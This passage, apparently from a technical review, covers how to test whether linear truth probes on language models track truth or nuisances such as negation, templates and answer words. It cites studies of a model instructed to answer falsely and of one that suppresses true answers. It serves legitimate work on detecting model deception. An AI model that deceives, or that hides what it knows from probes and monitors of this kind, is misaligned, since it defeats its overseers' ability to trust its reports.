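counterfactual change = (average change in s when an edit flips only N) ÷ (average s for T = 1 minus average s for T = 0)

A₁ is the AUROC of s for the nuisance among texts with T = 1, and A₀ is the same among texts with T = 0. The gap in the last formula comes from texts in which T and N are uncorrelated. A positive change means the edit moved the score in the direction expected from the training correlation.

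The table applies the measures to four artificial scores without noise, assuming that N equals T in 90 per cent of the training texts.

| Score | Decodability | Leakage | Conflict | Counterfactual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| T + 0.01N | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.01 |
| T + 0.5N | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| T + 1.5N | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

The last score depends more on the nuisance than on the target, yet its AUROC is 0.99. It ranks a pair wrongly only when both texts are exceptions to the correlation, which happens in 1 per cent of pairs (10 per cent of 10 per cent). Leakage reaches its maximum of 0.5 even when the score contains only a trace of the nuisance, because it depends only on how texts rank within a class. With noisy scores leakage varies more gradually, but it still doesn't measure the size of the effect the way counterfactual change does. Conflict is a stress test,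 and Klein warns against treating it as a measure of validity, because a score of −N would get a perfect 1 even though it doesn't include the target.

Large changes in opposite directions can also cancel in an average. The invented probe from the worked example has d = 0.2 + 1.0t + 1.5c + 0.4p. If we replace each affirmative statement with a negated one of the same truth value, "Paris is in France" becomes "Paris is not in Australia", and d falls from 3.1 to −0.7. "Paris is in Australia" becomes "Paris is not in France", and d rises from −1.9 to 0.3. The average change is −0.8, which is 0.4 times the gap of 2.0 between true and false statements. The average size of the change, ignoring sign, is 3.0, or 1.5 times the gap. The probe's dependence on the core proposition is visible only in the second average. Klein reports both kinds of average.

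### Equal accuracy, unequal sensitivity

Klein fitted 70 ordinary linear probes per setting to each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, varying the layer, the fitting method and its settings. When the nuisance matched the target in 90 per cent of the training texts, several probes, and in some settings most, had an AUROC statistically equivalent to the best probe's, within a margin of 0.01. The table gives the range of counterfactual change among the equivalent probes.

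| Nuisance | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Food sentiment | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negation | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
| First-person wording | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

On the biographies, 65 of the Qwen probes were equivalent to the best, which had an AUROC of 0.998. Changing the person's gender shifted the most sensitive of these probes more than four times as much as the least sensitive. AUROC did not predict which probes were more sensitive, and its rank correlation with counterfactual change ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 across settings.

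The low figures for negation understate how much the truth probes had learned to rely on negation. Moving from balanced to correlated training raised the median change by 0.09 to 0.11 for negation, not much less than the 0.11 to 0.16 for first-person wording. The negation figures were already lower with balanced training, probably because removing a negation can make an opinion sharper ("not good" becomes "bad"), which moves the score the other way.

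First-person wording appears in 66 per cent of the original negative reviews and 68 per cent of the positive ones, while negation appears in 64 and 30 per cent. The probes still relied on first-person wording at least as much as on negation, so their reliance depended on the correlation in the training sample, not in the original reviews. A truth probe could presumably learn to rely on "Yes" in the same way, even if the word has no natural connection with truth.

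Balanced training removed most of the systematic effect. For gender, negation and first-person wording, the average change among the near-best probes fell to within 0.08 of zero, but for food sentiment, up to 0.28 remained for Qwen. Probe outputs for individual reviews also still changed by a median of 0.25 in absolute terms, although the median signed change was only 0.07.

Overlapping directions explain part of what remains. The directions for service and food sentiment had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83, so an edit that moves the activation along one also moves it along the other. Balancing the data doesn't remove this effect from a difference-in-means probe, and the same could happen with t_G and t_P. If their lengths are 1 and 1.5 and their cosine similarity is 0.3, a difference-in-means probe fitted on a perfectly balanced set has a coefficient of 1 for statement truth and 1.5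 × 0.3 = 0.45 for the core proposition. Logistic regression can fit weights at right angles to t_P, and on the restaurant reviews the overlap affected Klein's logistic probes much less.

Researchers who have nuisance labels can choose a less sensitive probe without writing any edits. On the biographies, choosing the Qwen probe with the best conflict score on development data, instead of the best AUROC, lowered the counterfactual change from 0.22 to 0.13. The change fell to 0.03 when the candidates included probes fitted after erasing the nuisance within each target class. Erasure lowered the change in every setting and reduced AUROC by at most 0.007 on average, but the change for food sentiment with Qwen was still 0.34. Choosing by leakage was less reliable and sometimes made the probe more sensitive to negation.

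### Carrying the method over to truth

Sentiment and occupation are usually fairly clear from a text's words. A model judging whether Paris is in Australia has to recall a fact and combine it with any negation, so Klein's effect sizes may not carry over to truth probes. Klein also averaged activations over all the tokens, while truth probes normally read only the last one. Reading only Qwen's last token preserved the general pattern, but the range for gender among probes within 0.01 of the best AUROC widened from 0.09–0.42 to 0.10–0.74. Two other language models checked a sample of the accepted negation edits and rated 12 and 22 per cent of them as wrong.

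With factual statements, a researcher can check, for example in an atlas, that an edit left the truth unchanged. Swapping "Yes" for "No" also changes correctness unless the researcher changes the core proposition or the polarity as well, so the effect of the answer word should still be measured with the cell calculation. Edits are better suited to nuisances outside the product, such as the template, the order of the options or irrelevant text before the statement. In the invented example of templates A and B, moving a statement from one template to the other raised its score by 3, and the gap between true and false statements was 4. The counterfactual change is therefore 3/4, or 0.75, even though the AUROC was 0.998 in both templates.

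### Random labels, random directions and text alone

A probe with thousands of weights may also have memorised its training texts. To address this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each distinct word a random label and trained a second probe to predict it. They argued that only the probe itself can learn these labels, because they are arbitrary. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. For labelling parts of speech, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy.

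The random-label control needs to be adapted for truth probes. If each fact gets a random label and the test facts are new, no probe can beat 50 per cent, so the control doesn't measure memorising. Giving each country a random label works better, because the same countries recur in the test set. The probe's accuracy on those labels shows how easily it could have learned a list of countries.

Even then, a high control accuracy is hard to interpret. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the ideal solution to a control task is to memorise each word's label and guess for unseen words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that reached 74 per cent on its control task, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although other tests suggested the opposite. Activations carry much information about which word the model is processing,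 so a probe may be able to recover random labels attached to words.

High selectivity can also mislead. With contrast pairs, it doesn't show that the activations encode the target property, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes it as a sign that they do. When eight in ten statements are true, a probe that only detects "Yes" is highly selective, with an AUROC of 0.8 against about 0.5 for random labels.

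Shuffling the labels and repeating the whole analysis, as Vicidomini did, is still worthwhile. In one small test in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a probe for the right answer had an AUROC of 0.68. Shuffled labels gave 0.615, so the probe's score was closer to the baseline than a comparison with 0.5 would suggest.

Comparing the probe with random directions is a separate check, which tests whether the task is so easy that almost any direction would work. The untrained probes in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* averaged 75 per cent accuracy on some datasets. Choosing the better sign afterwards explains little of this, since random guesses on 100 test questions average only about 54 per cent when all the answers can be reversed to get the better score. Most of the remaining 21 points must come from the activations,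 where the right and wrong texts evidently differ along many directions. A fitted probe should clearly beat a few hundred random ones on the same texts, with the same freedom to choose the sign.

A third baseline is a predictor that uses only the text, like Garg's floor for the city statements. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that surface features of answers, together with heuristic labels, reproduce published probing results without access to activations. In the same study, a probe passed a fairly strict version of this test. A small model answered "YES" to all 1,200 logical conclusions it had to check, half of which were invalid. Probes on its activations scored 0.96 at telling valid from invalid conclusions, and 0.90 when the invalid ones used exactly the same words as the valid ones. Word counts alone would have failed in that second case, though word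 order could still have helped.

### Planted distractors

Farquhar and colleagues propose sanity checks for unsupervised probes. The main one is to deliberately add a feature to the prompts, as in the random-word experiment, and score the probe against both that feature and the truth. If the probe is scored only against the truth, one that has found the added feature looks the same as one that has found nothing.

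The probe needs to be refitted from different random starting points, since only some of their CCS probes found the planted word. The choice of sign also matters. In the experiment where Alice gives wrong answers about companies, they chose the probe's sign using only the other topics. If they had used all the texts, the sign of a probe that followed Alice's answers could have been reversed, so that it appeared right about companies and wrong about everything else.

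Researchers also compare the answers of different methods. If two methods have accuracies A and B and make mistakes independently, they should agree on a share AB + (1 − A)(1 − B) of the questions, or 82 per cent if both are 90 per cent accurate. Much higher agreement suggests that the methods follow the same feature, whatever their loss functions were meant to find. The comparison also includes a random probe as a floor and a supervised probe as a ceiling.

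Adding text after the answer is a milder test of the same kind. Roger found that a final full stop made no difference to CCS on the last layer of GPT-J, an older open-weight model, but that "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" made it much less accurate. Logistic regression was unaffected, so the information was still in the activations. CCS was more accurate on an earlier layer.

These checks can expose only the distractors that someone thinks to plant. Farquhar and colleagues expect the hardest distractors to be the beliefs of people the model can simulate, which would satisfy the same consistency conditions as the model's own knowledge.

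### Intervening on the activations

None of these tests shows whether the model uses the information the probe detects. Testing this requires intervening on the activations, as in the earlier interventions on Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, did this for the TTPD truth probe. They instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer factual questions falsely and split its activations into 16,384 learned directions called features, only some of which are active in any one text. They ranked the features by their alignment with the probe, and again by how strongly they influenced the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common. Removing shared features changed the model's answer for 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on how many they removed, compared with 6 per cent for features that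 only the probe used and 1 per cent for random ones.

The difference was smaller, at 12 against 8.5 per cent, when they ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the rest. Some difference is also expected because they selected the shared features partly for their influence on the answer.

In a run on 800 statements, removing shared features changed the model's answer from "True" to "False" 86 times and from "False" to "True" only 4 times. Tiwari and colleagues attribute this to the features carrying evidence of truth, so that removing them pushes the answer towards "False". But removing features that simply favor the word "True" would produce the same result, and the model's factual accuracy did not improve. An intervention can therefore fail to separate truth from the answer word, just as a probe can. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*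 (2026) makes the general point that a causal effect does not by itself identify the concept responsible for it.

An arbitrary reply code, already suggested for testing probes across templates, would also distinguish a truth direction from a direction for an answer word. If "K" means true in some prompts and false in others, shifting activations along a truth direction should make "K" more likely in the first group and less likely in the second. Shifting them along an answer-word direction would change the probability of "K" the same way in both groups.

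The opposite result, where a probe can read a direction but editing it has no effect, is also common. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), removing the direction that a probe used to detect falsehood restored the true answer in none of 25 prompts where Minerva-7B had suppressed it. Removing the direction for the false answer's own token restored it in 11. The probe can still be right about the text. Either this direction didn't drive the answer, or removing it left other copies of the information in place.

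This check also needs random directions for comparison, since a large enough push in any direction can change an answer. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a probe identified three types of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy, but each type came from a different dataset, so the probe may only have recognised the dataset. Pushing activations along the differences between types did not work significantly better than random pushes of the same size (p = 0.286). By their formula, this means that 5 of the 20 random directions did at least as well. With only 20, the p-value can't fall below 1/21, or 0.048, even if the tested direction does better than all of them. Using a hundred or more random directions would make a null result much more informative.

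### Judging a finished probe

The table matches each artefact with a test. The first five tests need truth labels and texts written for the purpose, while the last needs access to the running model.

| Artefact | Test | Result that counts against the probe | What passing does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer word | "Yes" score minus "No" score, averaged over a balanced set | An average that is large next to the truth effect | That single facts, or other datasets, show no preference |
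| Core proposition | AUROC and coefficients for negated statements | AUROC near 0 or 0.5, or a coefficient for c close to that for t | That the probe handles "and", "exactly two" or other constructions |
| Wording and template | Edits that keep the truth value, compared with placebo edits; held-out templates at a fixed threshold | Shifts well above the placebo level, or a jump in errors | That an unlike template would work |
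| Familiar word pairings | True statements with unfamiliar pairings; a predictor that sees only the text | Low scores for unfamiliar truths, or no advantage over the text | That the probe tracks truth and not common belief |
| Prominent distractor | A planted word or opinion, scored separately | Accurate prediction of the planted feature | That no unplanted distractor affects the score |
| Memorising, or a lucky choice of layer | Random labels, with the whole analysis repeated | Nearly the same result with random labels | That the signal is truth and not another real property |
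| Easy data | Random directions with the same choice of sign | Similar accuracy | That the fitted direction is the only good one, or the right one |
| Information the model doesn't use | Shifts along the direction, with random controls and a reversed answer code | No more effect than random shifts, or a push towards the same word under both codes | That the model believes the statement |
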